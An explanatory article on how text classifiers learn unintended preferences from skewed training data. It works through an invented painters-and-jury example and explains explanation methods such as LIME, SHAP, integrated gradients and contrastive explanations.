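# Unexpected preferences learned by text classifiers, and resampling training data to correct them

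## What is a learned preference in a text classifier?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a label or a score to a piece of text. Email services use classifiers to catch spam, and websites use them to find abusive comments. Developers rarely write a classifier's rules by hand. They train it on texts that people have labelled, and it learns which properties of the texts go with which label. A learned preference is a tendency to favour a label when a given property is present. Training does not distinguish the properties developers care about from those that happen to occur with a label, so a classifier can learn preferences they did not expect. For example, it may score a comment as abusive because it contains the word "gay", or favour an artist because the biography mentions oil paint. Researchers look for unexpected preferences with explanation methods, which estimate what a model's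 decision depended on. A common remedy is resampling, in which developers drop or repeat some training texts until the property and the label no longer go together.

### From words to a score

Logistic regression is one of the simplest text classifiers, and it is enough to show where a preference comes from. Training starts from a set of texts, each paired with its correct label, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, explain. The model represents each text by its features. A feature is any property of a text that a model could use, from a single word to a topic or a style. Every feature has a weight, a number that is positive if the feature counts towards the label and negative if it counts against. To score a text, the model multiplies each feature's value x by its weight w, adds up the products and adds a constant b:

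z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, then turns the score z into a probability between 0 and 1 using the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and the model assigns the label to anything above that. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds, so odds of three to one correspond to a score of ln 3, or about 1.10.

Jurafsky and Martin work through a short film review using made-up weights. The review has three words from a list of positive words (weighted 2.5 each), two from a negative list (−5.0 each), one "no" (−1.2) and three first- or second-person pronouns (0.5 each). The logarithm of its length, 4.19, has a weight of 0.7. With a constant of 0.1, the score is 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 that the review is favourable. Without length's contribution of 2.93, the score would be −2.1, a probability of about 0.11. The positive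 weight on length amounts to a preference for longer reviews, which in this case changes the classification from unfavourable to favourable.

In practice, the weights come from training. Training measures the model's error on each text with a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.70 on the correct label gives a loss of 0.36, and a probability of 0.30 gives a loss of 1.2. Training then adjusts the weights step by step to minimise the average loss over the training set. This ordinary form of training is called empirical risk minimisation. At each step, a text shifts a weight in proportion to the gap between prediction and label, multiplied by the value of that weight's feature in the text. The calculation does not include the developers' reasons for building the classifier.

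Most experiments on learned preferences before 2025 used neural networks such as BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. These networks build their own features from the raw text instead of starting from a list, and they have far too many weights to read one by one. They too are ordinarily trained to achieve a low average loss.

### Painters and a jury

In this invented example, a developer has short biographies of 1,000 painters and a record of which ones a jury shortlisted for a prize. The classifier predicts from a biography whether the jury shortlisted the painter. Six hundred of the painters work in oil and 400 in watercolour.

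| Medium | Shortlisted | Not shortlisted | Share shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 420 | 180 | 70% |
| Watercolour | 80 | 320 | 20% |
| All | 500 | 500 | 50% |

One hundred of the biographies also mention membership of an artists' association, and the jury shortlisted 90 of those 100 painters.

Now give a logistic model one feature only, the medium, with x = 1 for oil and x = 0 for watercolour. A watercolourist's score is b, and an oil painter's is b + w. The average loss reaches its minimum when the predicted probability for each medium equals the share that the jury actually shortlisted, because only then do the gaps between prediction and label cancel out within each medium. That fixes both numbers. For watercolour, b = ln(80/320) = −1.39. For oil, b + w = ln(420/180) = 0.85. The weight on oil is the difference:

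w = ln[(420/180) / (80/320)] = ln(9.33) ≈ 2.23

The figure 9.33 is the odds ratio, meaning that an oil painter's odds of being shortlisted are 9.33 times a watercolourist's. The finished model gives every oil painter a 0.70 probability of being shortlisted and every watercolourist 0.20, so it predicts that all the oil painters will be shortlisted and none of the watercolourists. No one asked for the medium to be judged, and the weight follows from the four counts in the table. It would be the same 2.23 if the two rows stood for left-handed and right-handed painters. It also doesn't depend on whether the counts came from the jury's taste or from the way somebody gathered the biographies.

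A model given only association membership learns a slightly larger weight, ln[(90/10) / (410/490)], or about 2.38. But it classifies only 58% of the painters correctly, compared with 74% for the model given the medium, because only a tenth of the biographies mention membership. A feature with a large weight can therefore have a small effect on overall accuracy. If a model were given both features, their weights would also depend on how many association members paint in oil.

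### Correlation in the data, preference in the model

In a one-feature model, the table of counts from the training data determines the model's weight, here 2.23, so it is easy to confuse a property of the data with a property of the model. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) distinguishes the two. It defines a label and an attribute as spuriously correlated in the data when knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label, P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y). Oil meets this definition because it raises the probability of being shortlisted from 0.5 to 0.7.

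If any correlation between a feature and a label counted as spurious, the word "excellent" in a favourable review would count too. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argued that single features of language correlate with labels in all but very rare circumstances, and that picking out the correlations that threaten a classifier's reliability takes knowledge of the subject. A usable definition of a spurious correlation is therefore a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task.

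Researchers disagree about what counts as "not part of the task". In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is due to chance or a third factor rather than causation. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found that 12 defined the term causally, 126 by whether the correlation would hold on new data, and 104 by whether it was relevant to the task. Calling a correlation spurious therefore involves a judgement about what the classifier is for, and so does calling a preference for oil a mistake.

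A strong correlation in the training data does not always become a preference. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and a close relative, RoBERTa, to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One pattern in the data, "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10.01, higher than the 9.33 for "oil", but neither model depended on it. Three other patterns associated with contradiction influenced BERT but not RoBERTa, although both were trained on the same data. A model with many available features can reach a low loss in several ways, so counting words in the training set can only suggest which preferences to look for.

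### Three meanings of "bias"

Much of the literature calls learned preferences "bias", a word with several meanings that Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) set out to distinguish in *Bias in Machine Learning*. Even the harmless constant b in the logistic model is called a "bias term". Three of the meanings matter here.

"Bias" can mean a skew in the data. Hellström and colleagues distinguish sampling bias, where the data contain too many or too few cases from some part of the population, from historical bias, where the data accurately record a world that has unwanted properties. The painters' 70% and 20% could reflect either kind of bias.

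It can also mean a skew in the model, such as the weight of 2.23. A classifier is meant to have some skew of this sort. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that developers of a model for toxic comments want it to give those comments higher scores. They use "unintended bias" only for a model that performs better on comments containing some identity terms (words that name a social group or community) than on comments containing others.

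Finally, people use the word for unfair treatment, which depends on how the scores are used. Dixon and colleagues imagine a model that scores comments too high whenever they contain the word "gay". If a website deletes high-scoring comments, its users will find it harder to discuss topics that require that word. If moderators instead read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner, and the other commenters lose out. If the site publishes comments in batches, perhaps nobody loses out. The model is the same in all three cases. Similarly, a preference for oil matters little in a tool that sorts an archive but a lot in one that decides whose application a jury reads.

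### Why a good test score hides the preference

Developers check a classifier on a test set, which consists of labelled texts that they kept out of training. They usually split one collection at random, so the test set has the same make-up as the training set. Suppose the painters' test set contains another 1,000 biographies in the same proportions as the table. The model that uses only the medium is right about 420 oil painters and 320 watercolourists, or 74% in all, where guessing would give 50%. A second classifier ignores the medium, uses what the biography reports about the work, and is right 72% of the time for both kinds of painter. It scores two points lower, so a developer who goes by the score will discard it. Now suppose a different jury shortlists half of the painters in each medium. The first model's accuracy falls to 50%, while the second's stays at 72% as long as the descriptions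 of the work predict the new jury's choices equally well.

For a small demonstration in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. All three also work on new pictures with the same arrangement, so testing on those cannot show which rule the network learned. It had learned position, and its performance fell to chance when the experimenters varied the positions.

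*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves that tuning by such a test favours some reliance on the wrong feature in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum. Each input had a core part, which determined the answer, and a spurious part, which only correlated with the core, like a boat and the blue background behind it. Bombari and Mondelli measured reliance on the spurious part by replacing the core with an unrelated one and computing how far the model's output still varied with the original answer. This reliance depends on regularisation, a penalty on large weights that developers routinely use to reduce error on new data. Without the penalty, and with enough data, the expected reliance is zero. But the penalty that gives the lowest error on data from the same source always lies in a range where reliance is positive and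 still growing as the penalty increases. The theorem concerns linear models and idealised data, so it does not transfer directly to a network like BERT, but it does show that the model with the best test score need not be the one with the fewest unwanted preferences.

Averaging also hides the damage. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) treats texts as one group if they share a label and the presence or absence of a given feature. The painters form four such groups, of 420, 180, 80 and 320. The medium-only model is right about everyone in two of them and wrong about all 180 rejected oil painters and all 80 shortlisted watercolourists. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is zero. Its overall accuracy is still 74%, because each group counts only in proportion to its size. *Spurious Correlations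 in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) notes that the ordinary training objective also takes no account of the spurious attribute, and that a model will tend to rely on that attribute if it is the easier one to learn.

Real classifiers show the same pattern less starkly. Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on sentence pairs like those described above, in which words such as "never" and "nobody" often accompany a contradiction. Their smallest group, pairs where the second sentence follows from the first despite such a word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. On a test set with those proportions, a model could get all of these pairs wrong and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. BERT's test accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group. Training accuracy would not have revealed the problem, since it was at least 99.9% in every group. Seven years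 later, Ravuru and Srivastava found a wider gap for the same model on online comments. Its accuracy was 92.6% on average and 59.0% on the worst of 16 groups, each defined by a toxicity label and an identity that the comment mentions. Such a gap can suggest a learned preference but doesn't establish one, since a small group may also be hard for other reasons.

Dixon and colleagues tried to repair their toxicity classifier by retraining it with extra harmless text containing identity terms. They compared the two versions on an ordinary test set of 31,866 held-out comments, measuring the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. This test showed no improvement, with the original at 0.960 and the repaired version at 0.959. The repaired version did better only on a second test of 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I am a gay person,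 ask me anything", where it scored 0.960 and the original 0.952. The researchers could build this second test, by inserting identity terms into fixed phrases, because they already suspected that those terms were causing the problem.

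## How does the make-up of a dataset create a preference?

The four counts that gave oil its weight of 2.23 could have arisen in different ways. The developer may have gathered the biographies from lopsided sources, or the people who wrote or labelled them may have had habits that correlated with one label. The jury may really have favoured oil. In a small group, chance alone can also tie a feature to a label.

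### Where the texts come from

Suppose the jury had no preference between media and shortlisted exactly half of the 840 oil painters and half of the 640 watercolourists it considered. The developer takes the shortlisted painters' biographies from a gallery's catalogue, which covers all 420 oil painters but only 80 of the 320 watercolourists. For the rejected painters, the developer uses a watercolour society's directory, which lists all 320 watercolourists but only 180 of the 420 oil painters. This produces the same table as before, so a classifier trained on it learns the same weight for oil, although the skew comes entirely from using a different source for each label.

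Researchers who collect abusive comments run a similar risk. Abuse is rare, so they often search for it instead of sampling comments at random. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found the most noticeable biases in datasets built this way. Classifiers scored much lower than earlier work had reported when tested under more realistic conditions with less of this bias. The harmless comments can be skewed too. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) showed that those in a widely used Wikipedia dataset lean towards topics specific to that platform, so a classifier could learn to treat discussion of Wikipedia itself as a sign that a comment is harmless.

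Merging datasets can have the same effect. *When More is Less* (2023) examines medical data pooled from two hospitals. If a disease is more common at one of them, any trace of the hospital in the data helps to predict the disease. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an extreme example with text. The experimenters fine-tuned a large language model (trained it further for one task) to tell code from prose, using only Spanish code and English prose. Given Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted the passages by language.

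### Who writes and labels them

Some datasets contain texts that people wrote specifically for them. To build SNLI and MultiNLI, two large collections of sentence pairs, researchers showed paid crowd workers a sentence and asked for three more: one that had to be true given the first, one that might be true, and one that could not be. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested whether the labels could be predicted from the workers' sentences alone in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. They trained a simple classifier, which used only the words and word pairs in a text, on the second sentence of each pair. Because the label describes how the two sentences relate, this classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common label, which is right 34% to 35% of the time. It got 67.0% right on SNLI and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets.

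The clues came from the workers' shortcuts. To write a sentence that must be true, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or deleted words. To write one that might be true, they added a purpose or a cause, which made these sentences longer. To write a contradiction, they used "nobody" or "no", or said the people in the scene were sleeping. "Cat" also pointed to contradiction, probably because so many of the original photo captions described dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their worked example gave "There are animals outdoors" as a sentence that must be true if two dogs are running through a field, and both "animal" and "outdoors" became clues to that label.

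Gururangan and colleagues then split the test pairs into those the half-input classifier had got right ("easy") and those it had got wrong ("hard"), and ran three leading models of the time on both. The best model, which saw both sentences, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. Pairs without clues may also be harder in themselves. The clues cannot account for everything the model had learned, because it still did far better than guessing on the hard pairs.

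People who label existing texts can also introduce a skew. If they mark one dialect as offensive more readily than another, a classifier trained on their labels learns to treat that dialect as a sign of offensiveness. *Measuring the Effects of Bias in Training Data for Literary Classification* (Bagga and Piper, 2020) cites a finding by Maarten Sap and colleagues that tweets in African American English were twice as likely as others to be labeled "offensive". The paper lists this among cases where a system reproduced a bias in its training data.

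### Past decisions in the labels

The painters' labels record a jury's decisions. If the jury shortlisted 70% of all oil painters and 20% of all watercolourists, the skew is historical bias, and better sampling does not help, because even a large random sample will have about the same rates. In the gallery example, the jury shortlisted half of the painters in each medium, and a random sample of the 1,480 painters would have shown this. The developer cannot distinguish the two cases by looking at the table and has to find out how the biographies were gathered.

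Bagga and Piper note that a classifier used to find the novels in a digitised library may add no skew of its own, but it cannot correct for books missing from the library.

### Should a single word ever predict the label?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argued that in a task requiring real understanding of language, no single word should carry information about the label. "Amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and meaning depends on how words combine. They call a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any single feature, which with two labels means P(y | x) = 0.5 for each feature x. Under this definition, any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

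They also modelled how people's habits break this condition. Imagine someone collecting examples from an unbiased source who, whenever a certain feature appears with the "wrong" label, throws the example away with probability r and draws another. Among the examples with that feature, the share with the favoured label becomes

p = 1/(2 − r)

This is 0.5 when r = 0 and rises to 1 as r approaches 1. Oil's share of 0.70 corresponds to r = 0.57, which is the proportion of rejected oil painters missing from the watercolour society's directory (240 of 420). The formula does not include the number of examples, so collecting more in the same way does not change the skew. Hiring more writers or labellers helps only if their habits differ enough to cancel out, and people who read the same instructions may all pick up the same habit.

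To find skewed features, Gardner and colleagues compare the observed share p̂ with the share p₀ expected if the feature were uninformative:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the feature occurs. For the painters, p₀ is 0.5.

| Feature | n | Label it goes with | p̂ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 600 | Shortlisted | 0.70 | 9.8 |
| Association membership | 100 | Shortlisted | 0.90 | 8.0 |
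| Watercolour | 400 | Not shortlisted | 0.80 | 12.0 |

Membership has a larger weight than oil in a one-feature model (2.38 against 2.23) but a smaller z. This is because z measures the strength of the evidence for a skew, and there are only 100 members. A test of thousands of words will find some that look skewed by chance, so the threshold has to be high. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI with a threshold equivalent to a z of about 5. With two equally common labels, a word that occurs 100 times would need a share of 75% to pass, while one that occurs 10,000 times would need only 52.5%. The test therefore picks up common words with slight skews. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest z for the "might be true" label.

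Such slight skews affected models. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model's probability for the label was higher with the high-z words, by an average of 14.7 percentage points for "must be true", 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for "might be true". In a second model, trained on a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the effect was only 2.2 points. They acknowledged that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so these figures may not reflect how much the same words matter inside a sentence.

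The argument is much more persuasive for sentence pairs than for reviews. Nothing about the word "cat" makes a sentence contradict another, whereas "amazing" normally expresses approval. Gardner and colleagues accept that using "amazing" makes sense if the aim is to classify reviews accurately. They object only if the aim is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Eisenstein imagines reviewers who like pizza, so that "pizza" and "amazing" are both associated with favourable reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" keeps the review favourable, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" makes it unfavourable. It is also much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. The z-statistic cannot distinguish the two words in these ways because it uses only their counts.

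Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that a model ought to learn some of these correlations. Writers leave most of the context unstated, and readers fill the gap with defaults, such as assuming that a person who receives a gift is happy. A model trained on a dataset with every such regularity removed would not learn these defaults. Balancing single words would also leave correlations between word pairs and labels. If "very good" and "not bad" are favourable and "very bad" and "not good" are unfavourable, each of the four words occurs equally often with each label, but a model can still memorise the pairs and then fail on "not very good".

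A recent experiment suggests that skewed sentiment words do less harm than the strict view implies. Ravuru and Srivastava found ten features in each of two collections of film reviews that were strongly associated with a label, with average odds ratios of about 5. They had enough examples to test 13 of the 20 on BERT, which they did by rewriting reviews to remove the feature while keeping the sentiment. Removing the feature did not significantly change BERT's predictions in any of the 13 tests. On sentence pairs, the same procedure showed that BERT depended on nine of ten skewed features. The sentiment result comes from a single training run.

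### Accidents in small groups

Skews can also arise by chance. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a feature that is unrelated to the label and present in half of all examples. In a class of n examples, each example after the first matches it with probability ½, so the feature is present in all n or in none with probability 2¹⁻ⁿ. For five shortlisted painters, that is 1/16. If the biographies contain 1,000 irrelevant words of this kind, about 62 will appear in all five shortlisted biographies or in none of them. Each additional shortlisted painter halves that number. Real words rarely occur in exactly half of all texts, so the figure is only an illustration.

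Examples from the larger class can expose these accidents. With five rejected painters as well, only about two of the 1,000 words would separate the groups perfectly, and with 50 almost certainly none would. But a word that doesn't separate them perfectly can still help a classifier fit the training data. Suppose a word occurs in all five shortlisted biographies and in 25 of the 50 rejected ones. Then every biography without it belongs to a rejected painter. If p₀ is the overall share of 5 in 55, the word's z is only 1.4, so it would fail the test as a likely accident, but ordinary training applies no such threshold and the classifier can still learn to use it.

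Hackstein and Bender tested the effect of adding negatives to a dataset of medical images from different hospitals. They kept the rare class at 100 images. One hospital's traces appeared in 90% of those images and in 10% of the common class. Accuracy averaged over the four groups (each class with and without the traces) was lowest when the classes were equal in size. It rose as they added images to the common class, then fell when that class was 30 times larger, because such a severe imbalance disrupts training. They did not test this on text.

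### How strong does the skew have to be?

Bagga and Piper varied the skew of their training data on purpose, whereas most studies start from a skewed dataset and look for its effects. They trained classifiers to tell fiction from non-fiction in 500-word passages from 866 Amazon bestsellers published between 2000 and 2016. The training set always had about 200 passages of each, and the non-fiction stayed the same. In one experiment they raised the share of a single genre (mystery, science fiction or romance) within the fiction from half to all. In two others, using only mysteries, they raised the share of passages with dialogue, or of passages by men, from none to all. The test set stayed evenly mixed, so they could see whether a classifier trained mostly on romance would miss other kinds of fiction.

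BERT's results hardly changed until a single genre made up about 90% of the training fiction. When all of the training fiction was romance, BERT's F1 score, which combines how much of the fiction it finds with how often it is right when it labels a passage as fiction, fell from 0.94 to 0.89. Romance then made up 38% of the fiction it correctly identified, compared with 33% in an even result. For a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, the share was 43%. Dialogue mattered only when all of the training fiction had it or none did. The author's gender had no clear effect even at the extremes, where the largest imbalance in the results was 54.4% women to 45.6% men, a difference of fewer than ten passages.

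These results are reassuring for this task, but a likely reason for them does not apply everywhere. Novels of all three genres probably share many features that non-fiction lacks, so a classifier can do well without using genre. Even at 90% romance, 20 of the training passages came from the other two genres. Bagga and Piper caution that results may differ for other periods, languages and tasks. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (2023) studied skewed associations between a concept in the text and the label. A stronger skew in the fine-tuning data made models rely more on the association, and models from the larger LLAMA2 family showed a similar pattern.

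### Why training favours easy features

When several features predict the label, a classifier tends to rely on the one that is easiest to learn. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, demonstrated this on artificial data. A single cut-off on the simple feature separated the labels, while each complex feature needed several because the labels alternated in five or seven bands. Any one feature could predict the label perfectly, but the networks used only the simple one, even alongside 249 complex ones. Shah and colleagues then added noise to the simple feature to limit its accuracy to 95%. The networks still relied on it alone and stayed at about 95%, although they reached 100% when trained on data without it.

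LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove how this can happen in a small network. In their data, the label depends on whether two inputs differ. Neither input predicts the label on its own, so the task is a competency problem. A third input agrees with the label in most examples. The network learns to use this third input first, and the weights on it grow exponentially. Once the third input brings the predictions close to the labels for most examples, little error remains to drive learning of the real rule. Accuracy approaches 100% where the third input agrees with the label and 0% where it does not. The proof requires the share of examples where they disagree to approach zero as the number of inputs grows. If that share stays fixed, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the real rule but also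 keeps the shortcut.

The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule costs a fixed number of bits to state, plus some extra bits for each example it predicts imperfectly:

total cost = cost of the rule + N × extra cost per example

Suppose the rule "oil painters get shortlisted" takes 50 bits to state and 0.30 extra bits per biography, while a rule about the work itself takes 2,000 bits and 0.15 per biography. For 1,000 biographies, the total is 350 bits for the first rule and 2,150 for the second. The second rule has the smaller total only above 13,000 biographies. In experiments with coloured handwritten digits, networks switched from one feature to another in the order that this theory predicts. More data can therefore weaken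 a preference even though, as Gardner and colleagues showed, it leaves the skew in place. This works only if the better feature predicts the labels more accurately. If the jury did favour oil, the medium will remain a useful predictor however much data is added. Marty and colleagues also found a risk with very large datasets, which can make it worthwhile to learn complicated cues peculiar to their sources.

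How easy a feature is to learn depends on the model. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that a language model's use of a feature depends on how easily the feature can be extracted after pretraining, the initial training on general text, and on how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it. If language was easier to extract than the difference between code and prose, this would explain why the model trained on Spanish code and English prose sorted by language. The network's design also matters. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes networks trained on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. Standard networks used only the digit, but changing the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input, could steer networks towards either half of the image.

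## How do explanations bring a learned preference to light?

In the one-feature painter model, the preference for oil is visible as a weight of 2.23. A neural network has no single weight for oil, so explanation methods look for its preferences indirectly, mostly by changing something and measuring the effect on the decision.

Suppose the developer trains a network on the full text of the 1,000 biographies, and it gives one painter a 0.90 probability of being shortlisted. The painter's biography describes harbour scenes in oil and mentions the artists' association. The developer wants to know what the 0.90 depended on.

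### Deleting words

One way to find out is to delete words and see what happens to the probability. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, turned this idea into a method called LIME. It produces an attribution, which gives each word a score for its share in the decision. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier:

1. Copy the text many times, deleting a random selection of words from each copy.
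2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that lightly edited copies count most.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from the words that remain, using at most K words.

The linear model's weights are the words' scores. In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

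Here z is an altered copy, z′ records which words it still contains, and f(z) is the classifier's probability for it. The closeness weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original text x grows, and σ sets how fast. Ω(g) penalizes the complexity of g. For text, it is zero up to K words and infinite beyond that.

Suppose that only two words in the painter's biography affect the network, "oil" and "association". There are then four versions to try, with these invented probabilities and weights:

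| Words kept | Probability of being shortlisted | Closeness weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 1 |
| "Oil" only | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| "Association" only | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The best-fitting linear model gives "oil" a score of 0.37 and "association" 0.27, so "oil", the medium, mattered most to this prediction. These scores apply only to this biography and close variants of it, and "oil" might have no effect on the prediction for another biography.

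To check that LIME finds the right words, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to simple classifiers that used at most ten words per text. LIME recovered over 90% of the words these classifiers used. It deletes words at random, so its scores can vary from run to run, a problem that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines. LIME also describes a text only by which words are present, so its word list would not show it if the network preferred long biographies.

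### Atheism, Christianity and email headers

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a support vector machine that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. The messages came from 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of posts to online discussion groups. The classifier labeled 94% of held-out messages correctly. But when LIME explained one of its predictions, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Deleting the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

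The developers' blog post, *LIME*, gives a similar example with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The forest correctly classified one message as being about atheism, with a probability of 0.57. "Host" contributed 0.14 of that and "NNTP" 0.12. Deleting both words lowered the probability to about 0.31, as expected from their scores, so the classifier would have got the message wrong.

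To measure how much the unhelpful words hurt the classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject. They also trained a second classifier on the same messages after removing many of those words by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who relied on the held-out messages would choose the original classifier, which does little better than guessing on the web pages. The researchers then asked crowd workers, who knew a little about religion but were not machine learning experts, which classifier would do better in the real world. The workers saw both classifiers' explanations side by side, for at most six messages and with at most six words highlighted in each. They were good at picking the cleaned classifier, and did best when LIME produced the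 explanations and an algorithm chose a varied set of messages.

In a second study, workers read the explanations and marked words that the original classifier should ignore. The researchers then retrained the classifier without those words. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes and removed about 200 words when the algorithm chose the messages. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know that those pages existed.

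In a third study, which used pictures, researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Before seeing explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

These studies show that people can use attributions to spot a bad cue when they can recognise it as bad. Header words and snow are easy to recognise because they obviously have nothing to do with religion or wolves. Oil paint is harder to judge because a jury might have had a reason to prefer it.

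### Gradient and Shapley scores

If the developer has access to the network's internals, computing scores from gradients takes less computation. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. In the one-feature painter model, the gradient of the probability with respect to the medium is w × p × (1 − p), which for an oil painter is 2.23 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.47. Changing the medium from watercolour to oil, however, raises the probability by 0.50. The two figures differ because the sigmoid is curved and the gradient gives its slope at only one point.

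Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), close this gap by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores add up to exactly F(x) − F(x′), which is 0.50 for the oil painter with watercolour as the baseline. Networks turn each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the baseline for text can be an embedding of zeros.

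Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) explains that here the features are the players and the prediction is the payout. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that word is added to the text, taken over every order in which the words could be added one at a time. In the four-version example, "oil" adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, an average of 0.35. "Association" adds 0.20 or 0.30, an average of 0.25. The two averages add up to 0.60, the difference between the prediction with neither word (0.30) and with both (0.90), whereas LIME's scores add up to 0.63.

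Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that among methods that add up one score per feature, only one solution has a set of desirable properties that includes this exact sum. Their method, SHAP, estimates that solution because a 100-word text has more than 10³⁰ subsets of words, too many to evaluate. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the approximations assume features are independent, but words in a sentence depend on one another.

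### Why this label and not another?

When a classifier has more than two labels, a high score for "oil" doesn't show which other label the word counted against. Suppose a classifier sorts painters into winners, shortlisted and rejected. The words that led it to label a painter a winner rather than rejected may differ from those that led it to choose winner over shortlisted.

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, answer such questions using the network's last layer. By that point the network has turned the text into a list of numbers, h. The last layer has a weight vector w for each label, and the label's score is the product w·h. To compare the predicted label with an alternative, they subtract one weight vector from the other:

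u = w(predicted) − w(alternative)

The predicted label is ahead exactly when u·h is positive. Anything in h at right angles to u supports both labels equally, so they discard it by projecting h onto u:

C(h) = (u uᵀ / uᵀu) h

Suppose h for one painter is (3, 1), with 3 for an exhibition record and 1 for oil. The weight vectors are (2, 1) for winners, (2, −1) for shortlisted and (−1, 0) for rejected, which gives scores of 7, 5 and −3. Between winner and shortlisted, u is (0, 2). The exhibition record adds 6 to both scores and cancels, so the winner's lead of 2 comes entirely from oil. Between winner and rejected, u is (3, 1), and the exhibition record accounts for 9 of the 10 points in the winner's lead.

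To measure how much a factor matters to such a comparison, Jacovi and colleagues remove it and see how far the predicted label's share of the two probabilities falls. With p for probabilities before the removal and q for those after, the measure is

δ = p(predicted) / [p(predicted) + p(alternative)] − q(predicted) / [q(predicted) + q(alternative)]

Removing oil reduces the winner's share against shortlisted from 0.88 to 0.50, so δ is 0.38. Against rejected, δ is less than 0.001.

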